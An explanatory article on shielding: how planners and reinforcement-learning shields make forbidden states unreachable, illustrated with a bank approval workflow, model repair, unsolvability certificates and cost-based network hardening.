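# Shielding: making forbidden states unreachable in planning and reinforcement learning

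## What shielding is and the terms it uses

Shielding is a way of keeping an automated agent out of states that someone has declared forbidden. The system's builder restricts the available actions until no sequence of them leads to a forbidden state, whatever goal the agent is pursuing. The term covers work in two branches of artificial intelligence. In automated planning, a program (the planner) searches a model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

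Reinforcement learning also has softer ways to discourage bad behaviour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article, lists two: engineers can shape the reward so that safe actions earn more, or they can add a second cost function that constrains the agent. The review notes that such penalties don't guarantee safety, because an agent may still pick an unsafe action even when it is making the best decision it can from what it has learned. Shielding removes the unsafe action, so its designers can prove that the agent stays safe, but someone has to supply a model of the environment good enough to support the proof.

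### An approval workflow with a flaw in it

In April 2026 researchers at J.P. Morgan AI Research used a small approval workflow to show how a forbidden state can go unnoticed in a model that looks sensible. The workflow has six facts and three actions. A case starts with its documents submitted and client concerns on record, and staff can then submit, escalate or approve it. A case must never end up both approved and escalated, because escalation sends it for a closer look, which has little point if somebody approves the case in the meantime.

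The table below reconstructs the example's three actions from its description. The number of facts and actions, the starting state and the route to failure follow that description. The facts `under-review` and `decision-pending` are guesses, and each action's exact contents may differ from the original listing.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| submit | `documents-submitted` | `under-review`, `decision-pending` | `documents-submitted` |
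| escalate | `under-review`, `client-concerns` | `escalated` | `under-review` |
| approve | `decision-pending` | `approved` | `under-review`, `decision-pending` |

Preconditions are the facts that must be true before anyone can take the action. Add effects are the facts it makes true, and delete effects are the facts it makes false. (Submitting deletes `documents-submitted` because that fact stands for a file waiting at intake, and nobody should be able to submit the same file twice.)

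The flaw in the table is hard to see when reading one row at a time. Escalating a case takes it out of ordinary review, which should prevent an ordinary approval. But `approve` depends on `decision-pending`, and `escalate` does not change that fact. Staff can therefore submit a case, escalate it and then approve it, which produces the combination the bank wanted to rule out.

### Planning tasks, states and plans

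The workflow is an example of a planning task, which consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. Planners make the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the state counts as false. The starting state doesn't include the fact that the case is approved, so the case counts as not approved.

An action applies in a state if all its preconditions are in the state. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, a primer on the field, give the standard formula for what happens next. If someone takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state *s′* is

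*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words: take the current facts, remove the delete effects, then add the add effects. The order matters only if an action deletes and adds the same fact, in which case the fact ends up true. All other facts carry over as they were. Here is the route to failure, one application of the formula at a time:

1. The case starts at {`documents-submitted`, `client-concerns`}.
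2. After submit, the state is {`client-concerns`, `under-review`, `decision-pending`}.
3. After escalate, it is {`client-concerns`, `decision-pending`, `escalated`}.
4. After approve, it is {`client-concerns`, `escalated`, `approved`}.

The only other path is for staff to approve the case straight after submission, which gives {`client-concerns`, `approved`}, where no action applies. Six facts allow 2⁶ = 64 possible states, but only five can be reached from this starting point, and one of those is forbidden. Someone might well object to approving a client with outstanding concerns too. That state is permitted here only because nobody declared it forbidden, and shielding does not protect against dangers that people forget to specify.

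A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, where each action is applicable in the state in which it is taken. The goal is usually something people want, but for shielding the modeller sets it to the forbidden property, here `approved` and `escalated` together, and gives the task to an ordinary planner. Any plan the planner returns is a way to reach a forbidden state. If no plan exists, the task is *unsolvable*, which is the result the modeller wants because it means no forbidden state can be reached.

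Whether a task is unsolvable depends on the starting state as well as the actions. A workflow that is safe for every case that starts at intake may be unsafe for a case imported half-finished from another system.

A loop-free plan never visits the same state twice (planning papers say "simple" or "loopless"). If staff could reopen a case and send it round again, the task might have infinitely many plans, but a finite task always has a finite number of loop-free ones. *Grounding* means replacing the placeholders in an action schema with specific objects. Modellers seldom write out every action by hand, so they write a schema and let software ground it. In the primer's example, a schema for moving *x* from one place to another becomes, among many other actions, moving the dog from the bedroom to the kitchen. The workflow above is already grounded, since it concerns a single case. In a model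 of a thousand cases, one line of a schema would stand for a thousand separate actions, and a modeller could correct all of them by changing that line or correct a single action on its own.

### Markov decision processes, policies and learning

Classical planning assumes that each action has one outcome and that the planner has the full model. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives an immediate reward for each transition. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

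The agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Over many rounds the agent adjusts its policy to make the expected *return* as large as possible. The return is the sum

*R* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. None of this requires the agent to have the probabilities beforehand. It learns from what happens.

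Planning and reinforcement learning are formally similar. Chen and colleagues treat a planning task as an MDP in which every transition has probability 0 or 1 and the process ends at the goal states. In practice, the two settings differ in access to the model. A planner can inspect every action before acting, whereas a learning agent typically finds out what an action does by trying it. In an example from the 2025 review, a drone delivers a package among buildings in a southwest wind. If the drone heads north from one particular square, it reaches the next square with probability *p* and hits a building with probability 1 − *p*, so an unshielded agent could learn about the wind by crashing.

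### Repairing the model, or filtering the choices

There are two places to intervene, and the first is the model itself. An edit adds or removes one fact in one action's preconditions, add effects or delete effects (the planning literature calls this "action modification"). A repair is a set of edits after which no forbidden state is reachable from the starting state. The workflow needs only one edit, which adds `under-review` to the preconditions of `approve`. After an escalation `under-review` is false, so `approve` no longer applies and the route to failure ends one step before the failure. Staff can still escalate cases and approve those that nobody has escalated.

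Modellers make a repair once, before anyone uses the model, and usually look for the one with the fewest edits, which is an optimisation problem. However, a repair with few edits can still do a lot of damage. Removing `approved` from the add effects of `approve` also takes one edit and also makes the task unsolvable, but it does so by preventing any case from ever being approved again. A repair or a shield is *permissive* to the extent that it leaves safe behaviour available, so this repair is much less permissive than the other one-edit repair.

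The second point at which to intervene is when the agent chooses an action. A runtime shield checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds. A *preemptive* shield acts before the agent decides, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent decides, passing safe actions to the environment and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones. The 2025 review calls these arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding.

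An action can be unsafe even if it doesn't lead straight to a forbidden state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so a shield that acted only there would be useless. The shield therefore has to keep the agent inside the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid forbidden states for ever, whatever the environment does. Engineers compute this region in advance from a model of the environment, so at run time the shield only has to look up whether an action stays inside it.

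If a learning agent ran the approval workflow behind a preemptive shield, the three actions would stay as they are in the table, including the flaw, but the shield would remove `approve` from the agent's list once a case was escalated. This would create a problem that the repair did not have. Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to leave at least one action available at every step, and `approve` is the only action in an escalated case. The designer would have to add a harmless action, such as waiting. Otherwise, escalation would lead to a state with no safe action, and the shield would have to block `escalate` too.

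The two forms are closely related. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a preemptive shield amounts to a new MDP with the unsafe actions removed from each state, which resembles an edited model. But a repair has to express every restriction through an action's preconditions and effects, which hold wherever the action appears, while a runtime shield can remove an action in one state and leave it in the next. A runtime shield also sits between the agent and the world, and it gives no protection if someone switches it off. A repair doesn't need anything to keep running, but it changes only the description of an action. If the bank's real software goes on approving escalated cases, somebody still has to change the software.

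### Where the name comes from

The word "shield" entered this literature from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to protect circuits too complex to verify in full. They attached a small "safety shield" that monitors a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may have elaborate algorithms for traffic flow, the time of day and the weather, none of which need to be verified. The shield enforces rules such as never showing green to both roads at once. The combined system must always obey the rules, and the shield must change the circuit's behavior as little as possible. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem and Könighofer, credited this idea and adapted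 it to learning agents.

The J.P. Morgan researchers did not apply the name to planning until April 2026. They use "planning task shielding" to mean finding the routes to a forbidden state (a "flawed state") and editing the actions until no route is left. Researchers were already repairing planning models before then. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) starts from "negative plans", which work in the model but fail in reality, as when a robot's plan has it pick up an object that its arm cannot reach. Someone supplies these plans and marks the step at which each one fails. The method then finds the fewest edits that make every negative plan fail at its marked step and every "positive plan" work. A positive plan is one that is feasible in reality but that the flawed model rules out.

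Their aim is a model that matches the world, and a repair can succeed on every listed plan while unlisted plans still reach the same goal. Planning task shielding is stricter: the repair fails if even one plan still reaches the goal. It also has no list of good plans that must work after the repair, so a repair that removes approval altogether can count as a success.

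## Finding out whether a forbidden state can be reached

Before repairing a model, a modeller can check whether it needs repair by giving an ordinary planner the forbidden property as its goal. The planner can return either a plan, which is a route to a forbidden state, or a proof that no plan exists.

A plan is much easier to check than a proof that no plan exists. Anyone can replay a plan one action at a time and see where it ends, and programs called plan validators do this routinely. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found bugs in existing validators and built one with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. Replay can't check the claim that no plan exists, because that claim covers every possible sequence of actions.

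Security researchers used planners to check systems for flaws well before this was called shielding. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026), the source of the approval workflow, cites Boddy and colleagues (2005) and Hoffmann (2015) on flaws in computer security, and a 2021 paper by Pozanco and others on cryptographic protocols. The researchers in this earlier work modelled the system as a planning task with a security breach as the goal, so any plan was a possible attack. When the planner found one, a domain expert read it and changed the actions by hand to try to fix the problem. Pozanco and colleagues point out that a local fix may create a new flaw elsewhere, which the expert must then fix too.

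### The reachable states of the approval workflow

For a small model, a program can simply list every reachable state. It begins with the starting state, tries every action in each state on the list, and adds any state it has not seen before. The list is complete when there is nothing left to add. For the unrepaired workflow it has five entries:

| State | Facts that are true | Actions that apply |
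|---|---|---|
| 0 | `documents-submitted`, `client-concerns` | submit, to state 1 |
| 1 | `client-concerns`, `under-review`, `decision-pending` | escalate, to state 2; approve, to state 3 |
| 2 | `client-concerns`, `decision-pending`, `escalated` | approve, to state 4 |
| 3 | `client-concerns`, `approved` | none |
| 4 (forbidden) | `client-concerns`, `escalated`, `approved` | none |

The better of the two one-edit repairs in the previous section makes `approve` also require `under-review`. With that repair, no action applies in state 2, and the list contains only states 0 to 3. This proves the repaired task unsolvable because the list is complete; if it were incomplete, the forbidden state could be the next entry. Completing the list soon takes a lot of computation, since thirty facts already allow more than a billion states.

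### Writing the forbidden property as a goal

A planning goal is a set of facts that must all be true together, which suits a rule like "never both approved and escalated". The check also catches temporary violations, because a plan may stop as soon as the goal holds, even if a later action would have undone the violation.

Many rules are more complicated. Suppose the bank forbids approving an escalated case and also forbids approving a case with client concerns on record. A goal can't contain "or", so the modeller adds a new fact, `violation`, and two detecting actions whose only effect is to make it true. One requires `approved` and `escalated`, and the other requires `approved` and `client-concerns`. The goal becomes `violation` alone. The planner would now find a shorter route to failure, in which staff submit the case and approve it, and the second detecting action fires. The detecting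 actions don't correspond to anything the bank's staff do, so a repair must not change them. Otherwise it could make `violation` unreachable by disabling them, while staff could still approve forbidden cases.

Zhang and Muise (2020), in *Action Usability via Deadend Detection*, used much the same method to debug models. To test whether an action can ever happen, they give it a new fact as an effect and make that fact the goal, so a plan exists exactly when the action is usable.

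A rule may also forbid a state in which something is missing, such as approval without a signature. The goal can list only facts that are true, so the modeller adds the opposite fact, `unsigned`, which is true from the start until signing deletes it.

Checking a rule about the order of actions requires a record of earlier actions. The bank might let staff escalate a case they have already approved, since new concerns may come up, but never let them approve a case after escalating it. Both orders can end in the same state, so the final facts aren't enough to distinguish them. The modeller can make `escalate` add a fact `was-escalated`, which no action deletes, and then add a copy of `approve` that also requires `was-escalated` and adds `violation`. A plan can then reach `violation` only by approving a case after escalating it. Each such fact doubles the number of possible states, which is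 a reason to add only those that a rule needs.

### Avoid conditions

A modeller may want to keep the ordinary goal but forbid certain states along the way. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem using avoid conditions, which are formulas that must be false in every state the plan passes through. In one set of test problems, vehicles have to make deliveries without using particular combinations of roads.

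They tried three ways of writing the condition into an ordinary planning task. In the first, every action and the goal require the condition to be false. The second adds a small automaton that the planner updates between actions and that blocks the plan once the condition has held. In the third, every action requires a derived fact to be false, where a derived fact is one set by a rule instead of by any action's effects. As a baseline, they left the actions unchanged and had the search discard any state in which the condition held.

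They also went beyond the baseline by predicting when a path would make the condition true, much as the car's shield in the previous section has to act well before the cliff. The most successful method learns *traps*. A trap is a set of states that contains no goal state where the condition is false, and that the agent cannot leave without making the condition true, so the search can discard the whole set.

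| Method | Plans found, out of 573 solvable tasks | Proofs found, out of 290 unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 40 |
| Derived fact | 152 | 65 |
| Discarding states | 271 | 83 |
| Discarding states and learning traps | 279 | 139 |

Preconditions did worst in both columns. The planner has to convert formulas into a standard form before searching, and it repeats this conversion for every action when the formulas are preconditions, but does it only once with the automaton. The conditions in these tests were long lists of alternatives, which can grow exponentially when converted, so a short rule about two facts should take far less computation. Still, discarding states requires no conversion and solved far more tasks.

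The precondition encoding is also limited because it stops the agent from acting *in* a forbidden state, but not from entering one. If every action in the approval workflow required "not both approved and escalated", staff could still submit, escalate and approve, because the forbidden combination appears only after the last step. A planner with an ordinary goal would never choose that route, since no action is possible afterwards. The encoding still doesn't fix the workflow, because a careless clerk might choose it.

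### Proving that no plan exists

Planners can often prove a task unsolvable without visiting every reachable state. One common shortcut is to ignore delete effects, so that facts stay true once they become true. This can only make a goal easier to reach, so a goal that is unreachable without deletes is also unreachable with them. With this shortcut, a planner can immediately confirm the crude repair from the previous section, which removed `approved` from the add effects of `approve`, because no action adds `approved` any more. It cannot confirm the better repair this way, because that repair depends on `escalate` deleting `under-review`.

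Whatever shortcuts the planner takes, its user has to trust that the programmers got them right. The organisers of a 2016 competition for proving unsolvability worried enough about guessing that they disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a task there as unsolvable. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that the planner should also output a certificate, which a separate and simpler program can check. The basic kind is a set of states that meets three conditions:

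1. It contains the starting state.
2. It contains no goal state, which here means no forbidden state.
3. No action leads out of it.

Such a set exists exactly when there is no plan. If there is no plan, the set of reachable states meets all three conditions. If there is a plan, any set that meets the first and third conditions must contain every state along the plan, including the forbidden one at the end, so the set fails the second condition.

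The set may be larger than the set of reachable states, and a larger set is sometimes much easier to describe. For the repaired workflow, the set can be described in one sentence: at most one of `documents-submitted`, `under-review`, `escalated` and `approved` is true. The starting state fits this description, and a forbidden state doesn't, because two of the four facts are true in it. Each action requires one of these facts, deletes it and adds one other, so no action can make a second one true. The description covers 20 of the 64 possible states, although only four are reachable, and the checker doesn't have to list any of them. In the unrepaired workflow, the third condition fails because `approve` can add `approved` while `escalated` is true.

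Writing and checking certificates takes extra computation, so many of a planner's unsolvability proofs can go unchecked. Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to an existing planner and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. Using the shortcut that ignores deletes, the original planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable. The version that also wrote certificates finished 136, and the checker verified 123 of those within its limits. With a method based on simplified copies of the state space, the original planner proved 223 tasks unsolvable, the certificate-writing version finished 191, and the checker verified 155.

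A year later, *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaced the single set with a chain of small steps about *dead* states, which no plan passes through. Under its rules, for instance, every subset of a dead set is dead, and a task is unsolvable if its starting state is dead. This lets a planner combine arguments from several methods in one proof. On almost the same collection of tasks, the planner that ignores deletes now produced 168 proofs, and the checker verified 167.

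In two domains, the checker also rejected proofs from a planner written by other researchers. Eriksson and colleagues traced the problem to the planner's code, which computed a stronger estimate than the one described in its paper. Once they added the missing information, the checker accepted the proofs. The planner's verdicts may have been right, but for reasons missing from its paper.

More recent certificates can also prove that no plan costs less than a given amount. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracking which states are reachable at which cost. An off-the-shelf proof checker can verify the core of the argument. This could be useful in security, where a defender might settle for knowing that every attack is expensive.

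### What still needs trust

A checker is also software, so it can have bugs. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, a 2026 master's thesis, develops a checker for the 2018 proof system in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove that their code is correct. The program is available as the *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*.

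Planners usually ground a model first, so even a perfect checker can check the certificate only against the grounded version. If the grounding software dropped one of the bank's approval actions by mistake, the certificate could be valid even though the bank's model was unsafe. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a "trust gap". They built a grounder that produces its own checkable proof, but it works for logic solvers and not yet for planners.

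In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) describe a system for planning problems whose actions take time. They give a machine-checked proof that its translation step is correct, but they list other parts that users still have to trust, including the program that reads the model, the grounder, the compiler and the hardware.

Their results also show why a timeout doesn't prove that no plan exists. Of 397 test problems, the system proved 75 unsolvable, ran out of time on 176, ran out of memory on 135, and crashed or gave no verdict on the other 11. The unverified model checker nuXmv proved 146 unsolvable, so one program's failure to reach a verdict is little evidence of what another could prove.

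If Zhang and Muise's solver runs out of time, they treat the action as usable, so every action they label "unusable" really is. The same policy makes sense for shielding, with a forbidden state treated as possibly reachable until it is proved unreachable.

### When a correct answer misleads

When the forbidden property already holds in the starting state, the planner returns an empty plan, which a reader or script could mistake for a failure to find one. Pozanco and colleagues note that no change to the actions can repair such a task. Someone has to correct the starting state or reconsider the rule.

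A larger danger is that the model leaves out something people can do. If the bank's administrators can override any decision but nobody wrote an `override` action, the planner will never find a route that uses it. A mistake inside an action can have the same effect. Zhang and Muise describe a cargo model in which someone wrote the two parts of a location fact in the wrong order, so no aircraft could load a package, and therefore none could unload one. In a safety check, an error like that makes the model look safer than it is. It is therefore worth testing that every action is usable before trusting a proof that the forbidden state is unreachable. The test will not find actions that nobody wrote down, so the modeller also has to ask the people who do the work what they can do.

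The proof also covers only the starting state given to the planner. If a half-finished case enters the repaired workflow already `escalated` but still `under-review` and `decision-pending`, staff can put it in a forbidden state with one action, by approving it. To check several starting states at once, the modeller can begin with an empty case and add a setup action for each state, with a fact that allows only one setup action to run. A certificate can also help, because it covers every starting state in its set. For the repaired workflow, the bank could accept any imported case in which at most one of the four facts is true and have a person check the others.

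## Deciding which edits to actions are allowed

Once a planner has found a route to a forbidden state, somebody has to decide which edits a repair may make. An edit adds or removes one fact in one of an action's three lists. The approval workflow has six facts and three actions, so there are 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible edits. Many of them are absurd, and some that look sensible would change nothing in the bank itself.

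Pozanco and colleagues define a *shielding task* as a pair ⟨*P*, *M*⟩, where *P* is a planning task whose goal is the forbidden property and *M* is the set of allowed edits. A solution is any subset of *M* that makes *P* unsolvable, and it is optimal if no other solution has fewer edits. The edits can change only the actions, not the facts, the starting state or the goal.

### Why three kinds of edit are enough

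Each list can gain or lose a fact, so there are six kinds of edit. Pozanco and colleagues need only three: adding a precondition, removing an add effect and adding a delete effect. These are *weakening* edits, meaning the edited action applies in fewer states or leaves fewer facts true. The workflow has 28 such edits.

Weakening edits can remove paths to a forbidden state but can't add new ones. To see why, take any sequence of actions executable in the edited task and run it in the original task too. Let *s*ᵢ be the state after *i* steps in the original task and *s*′ᵢ the corresponding state in the edited one. The claim is that *s*′ᵢ is always a subset of *s*ᵢ.

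1. Both runs begin in the same starting state, so the claim holds at step 0.
2. Suppose it holds at step *i*, and the edited action *a*′ applies next. The original action *a* has no preconditions that *a*′ lacks. They are therefore all true in *s*′ᵢ, and so in the larger state *s*ᵢ, which means that *a* applies too.
3. The original action deletes no more than the edited one and adds at least as much. Hence (*s*′ᵢ \ del(*a*′)) ∪ add(*a*′) is a subset of (*s*ᵢ \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), and the claim holds at step *i* + 1.
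4. If the edited run ends with all the forbidden facts true, they are also true at the end of the original run.

Every route to failure in the edited task was therefore a route to failure before. The number of routes may stay the same, since some edits do nothing. (Pozanco and colleagues end their proof with a strict inequality, which is slightly too strong. The result also covers plans in general, not loop-free plans counted on their own, which matters when a method works from a list of them.)

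A smallest repair never needs any other kind of edit. If a repair also removes a precondition, putting it back is a weakening edit, which can't open a route, so the task stays unsolvable with one fewer edit. The same goes for a repair that adds an add effect or removes a delete effect.

A modeller with a short list of allowed edits can test the list by applying all its weakening edits at once and calling the planner. If the planner still finds a route to a forbidden state, no selection from the list will work, and the modeller has to allow an edit that isn't on it.

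Fixing one flaw by hand may create another, as the previous section noted, but the proof also limits this risk. An expert who makes only weakening edits can't create a new route to any forbidden state, provided that the model meets one condition.

### When an action requires a fact to be false

The condition is that preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. Many planning models don't meet it. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) gives each action a second list of preconditions for facts that must be false. In such a model, an agent can have more options when fewer facts are true.

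An example with two actions shows the problem. A payment starts with the fact `on-hold`, and the forbidden property is `paid`. The action `review` requires `on-hold` and adds `reviewed`. The action `pay` requires `on-hold` to be false and adds `paid`. No action deletes `on-hold`, so the forbidden state is unreachable. If an edit adds `on-hold` to the delete effects of `review`, staff can review the payment and then pay it. The proof fails at step 2 because `pay` applies in the smaller state but not in the larger one.

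Removing an add effect can cause the same problem if that effect put the payment on hold. Adding an ordinary precondition is still safe, because it only restricts when an action applies and doesn't change the resulting states.

A modeller can avoid this problem by introducing an opposite fact, as the previous section did with `unsigned`. If `pay` requires `not-on-hold`, deleting `on-hold` no longer enables `pay`, and the proof holds again. But the edited model then contains a payment that is neither on hold nor not on hold, which is impossible for a real payment. For paired facts, it is simplest to forbid edits to effects and allow only new preconditions.

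### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

Pozanco and colleagues found two kinds of degenerate repair among those their methods returned. One came from Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks. Adding the precondition `on(d,d)`, which means that block *d* is standing on itself, to any action permanently disables that action with a single edit.

The other example came from Satellite, a domain in which spacecraft calibrate instruments and take pictures. One method changed the calibration action so that it required the instrument to be calibrated already. If the instrument doesn't start out calibrated and no other action can calibrate it, the calibration action can never be performed. Two other methods instead removed "calibrated" from the action's add effects, which Pozanco and colleagues point out has the same result.

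The approval workflow has plenty of repairs like this. Checking its 28 weakening edits against the single route to failure shows that 17 of them are complete repairs on their own. Thirteen of those leave the bank unable to escalate any case, or unable to approve any, or both. Here are the remaining four:

| Edit | Effect on the workflow |
|---|---|
| `approve` also requires `under-review` | Staff can't approve a case they have escalated |
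| `escalate` also deletes `decision-pending` | Escalating a case withdraws the pending decision |
| `escalate` no longer adds `escalated` | Staff can escalate a case and then approve it, but the model doesn't record the escalation |
| `approve` also deletes `escalated` | Staff can approve an escalated case, and doing so erases the record of the escalation |

The edits in the last two rows are worse than making no edit. With either of them, a planner will correctly prove that `approved` and `escalated` never hold together, while staff go on doing what the bank wanted to prevent. Pozanco and colleagues mention removing `escalated` from the escalation's effects as one possible fix for their version of the workflow, but say the best choice depends on what the actions mean. If `escalated` records something that really happened, removing it only hides that event.

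Pozanco and colleagues deal with impossible preconditions by restricting *M*, and some restrictions are easy to automate. A program can work out which facts could ever become true if deletes are ignored, and exclude new preconditions on all other facts, such as `on(d,d)`. It can also exclude any new precondition that only the action itself can make true. To rule out the hidden escalations, the modeller can disallow edits to any effect that mentions a fact in the forbidden property.

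These filters don't catch every bad edit. Suppose an edit made `escalate` also require `approved`. That fact can become true, and a different action supplies it, so the edit passes both automatic filters. But approving a case deletes `under-review`, which `escalate` also needs, so nobody could escalate a case. Finding this problem requires a separate test of the whole repaired model.

### Edits that someone can carry out

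It is safer to allow only edits that describe changes people can make. Bercher and colleagues discuss environment design, a field that works this way. Most model repair assumes that the model misdescribes the world, but in environment design the model is accurate and a designer changes the world to get better behaviour. In their example, a robot navigates a cluttered warehouse, and a supervisor can move shelves that the robot can't. Every edit has to match a change that someone can carry out, so researchers in this field usually assume they are given a list of possible changes.

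Shielding an approval workflow is similar if the table describes the bank's software correctly. A new precondition is then usually a check, such as disabling the approve button unless the case is under review. A new delete effect is an automatic consequence, such as withdrawing the pending decision. Removing an add effect is often harder to justify because editing the model may not change what the action does. For example, mopping still wets the floor if a modeller removes "the floor is wet" from its effects.

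Whether an edit is allowed also depends on whose action it changes. The bank can add a check to its own approval step, but it can't control how a fraudster forges a document. Edits to the fraudster's actions belong in *M* only if the bank can cause them indirectly, for instance by refusing scanned documents.

Another choice is whether to edit single actions or whole schemas. Pozanco and colleagues edit individual grounded actions and leave schemas for future work. In a model with a thousand independent cases, each with its own route to failure, their definition would require a thousand edits. Those edits could also be inconsistent. A smallest repair could require `under-review` for one case and make approval impossible for another, since each counts as one edit. Editing the schema avoids both problems and also covers cases that arrive later. The subset proof still applies, because weakening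 a schema weakens all its instances.

Editing a schema needlessly restricts instances that were never on a path to failure. If only one branch of the bank escalates cases, the new check still applies to staff at every other branch.

Another natural limit on edits comes from schemas. Bercher and colleagues describe a rule, from work by Lin and others, that an action's preconditions and effects may mention only the action's own arguments. A schema for driving truck *t* from one place to another could gain a precondition about *t* or those two places, but not about another truck. In Blocksworld, a modeller couldn't disable an action on blocks *a* and *b* with a fact about block *d*. The rule would still allow the schema for stacking *x* on *y* to require that *x* is on *x*, so the filter for impossible facts is still necessary.

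### Edits with prices

Two of the workflow's one-edit repairs are sensible, so the modeller can't choose between them by counting edits. Instead, the modeller can give each edit a weight based on the work it takes, then look for the repair with the lowest total weight. If the check on `approve` takes a programmer a day and withdrawing pending decisions takes a month of renegotiating procedures, the bank will prefer the check. Giving every edit a weight of 1 brings back the original problem of finding the fewest edits, and giving an edit infinite weight rules it out.

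Network security researchers introduced prices in stages. In 2002, Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, studied graphs that contain every path by which an intruder can reach a goal. In their small example, an intruder outside a firewall has four types of attack and wants full control of one of the two machines inside, which runs a database. The intruder could succeed without attacking the remote-login server, but needed all three other types: planting a trust file through the file-transfer service, logging in remotely, and overflowing a buffer on the target machine. Blocking any one of those three would therefore protect the database. Adding two machines and four types of attack produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, which is impractical to analyse by eye.

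The aim is to find the smallest set of attacks such that every path uses at least one of them. This is equivalent to minimum hitting set, which is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. A greedy method does reasonably well. It repeatedly removes the attack that appears in the most combinations still open to the intruder, until no path is left. If no attack appears in more than *d* combinations, the set it removes is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d* times as large as the smallest set, or about 5.2 times for *d* = 100.

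Some of Jha and colleagues' attack rules require a fact to be false. For example, an intruder attacks a login server only on a machine they don't already fully control. Removing an attack is still safe, because it has the same effect as giving the attack a precondition that never holds.

An administrator can't delete an attack directly, so Jha and colleagues add a second step that finds the fewest security measures that stop the chosen attacks. Choosing the attacks first can lead to more measures than necessary. The smallest set of attacks might contain two that each need a separate patch, even though a single firewall rule could stop three other attacks and close every path. The method also counts all measures equally, whether they take five minutes or require shutting down the company's email.

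A year later, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, assigned each measure a cost and minimised the total. They also chose among the network's initial conditions rather than among attacks, which let them avoid redundant measures. In planning terms, this removes facts from the starting state. Pozanco and colleagues exclude such changes from their definition, but the subset proof would still hold, because it only requires the edited run to start from a subset of the original state.

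*Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) made the defender a planner as well. The name comes from a game in economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. Here the leader is the defender, who can close a port on a machine or patch its software, and each fix has a cost. The follower is the attacker, who then looks for the lowest-cost plan that still works. For every state *s* the defender can bring about, *L*(*s*) is the lowest cost of getting there, and *F*(*s*) is the cost of the attacker's best plan from there, or ∞ if the attacker has no plan.

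They compute a *Pareto frontier* instead of combining the two costs into one score. The frontier contains each option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it costs the defender no more and the attacker no less, and is better on at least one count. Suppose an attack costs 3 if the defender does nothing, closing a port for 1 raises this to 5, and a patch for 4 makes the attack impossible. All three options are on the frontier. A fix that costs 2 and raises the attacker's cost to 4 is not, because closing the port is cheaper and more effective. The cheapest option with *F* = ∞ is equivalent to a priced repair, and the rest of the frontier shows what a defender with less money can buy.

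In the network tests, the cost of an attack step is the negative logarithm of its probability of success. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the attacker's lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to work. The search tries combinations of fixes and calls an ordinary planner on each to find the best remaining attack. Once it finds a combination that makes the attack impossible, it can discard all combinations with a higher cost. Even so, the number of available fixes strongly affected how many of the simulated networks it could solve within half an hour.

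*Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (Torralba, Speicher and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of planner calls. When its program finds an attack, it works out every combination of fixes that would fail to stop that attack and rules them all out together. On 1,018 new test tasks, using the same planner for the attacker, the older search solved 601 and the new one solved up to 786.

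Torralba and colleagues also noticed that most of the original test tasks had tiny frontiers, often with only a choice between doing nothing and making the goal unreachable with a few actions. This was partly because the goal was all-or-nothing. If an attacker has to compromise every machine to succeed, protecting one machine counts as complete success for the defender, even if the attacker compromises all the others. They therefore let the attacker collect a reward for each compromised machine. A modeller who writes forbidden properties should watch for the same problem, because a repair only has to make one of the listed facts unreachable.

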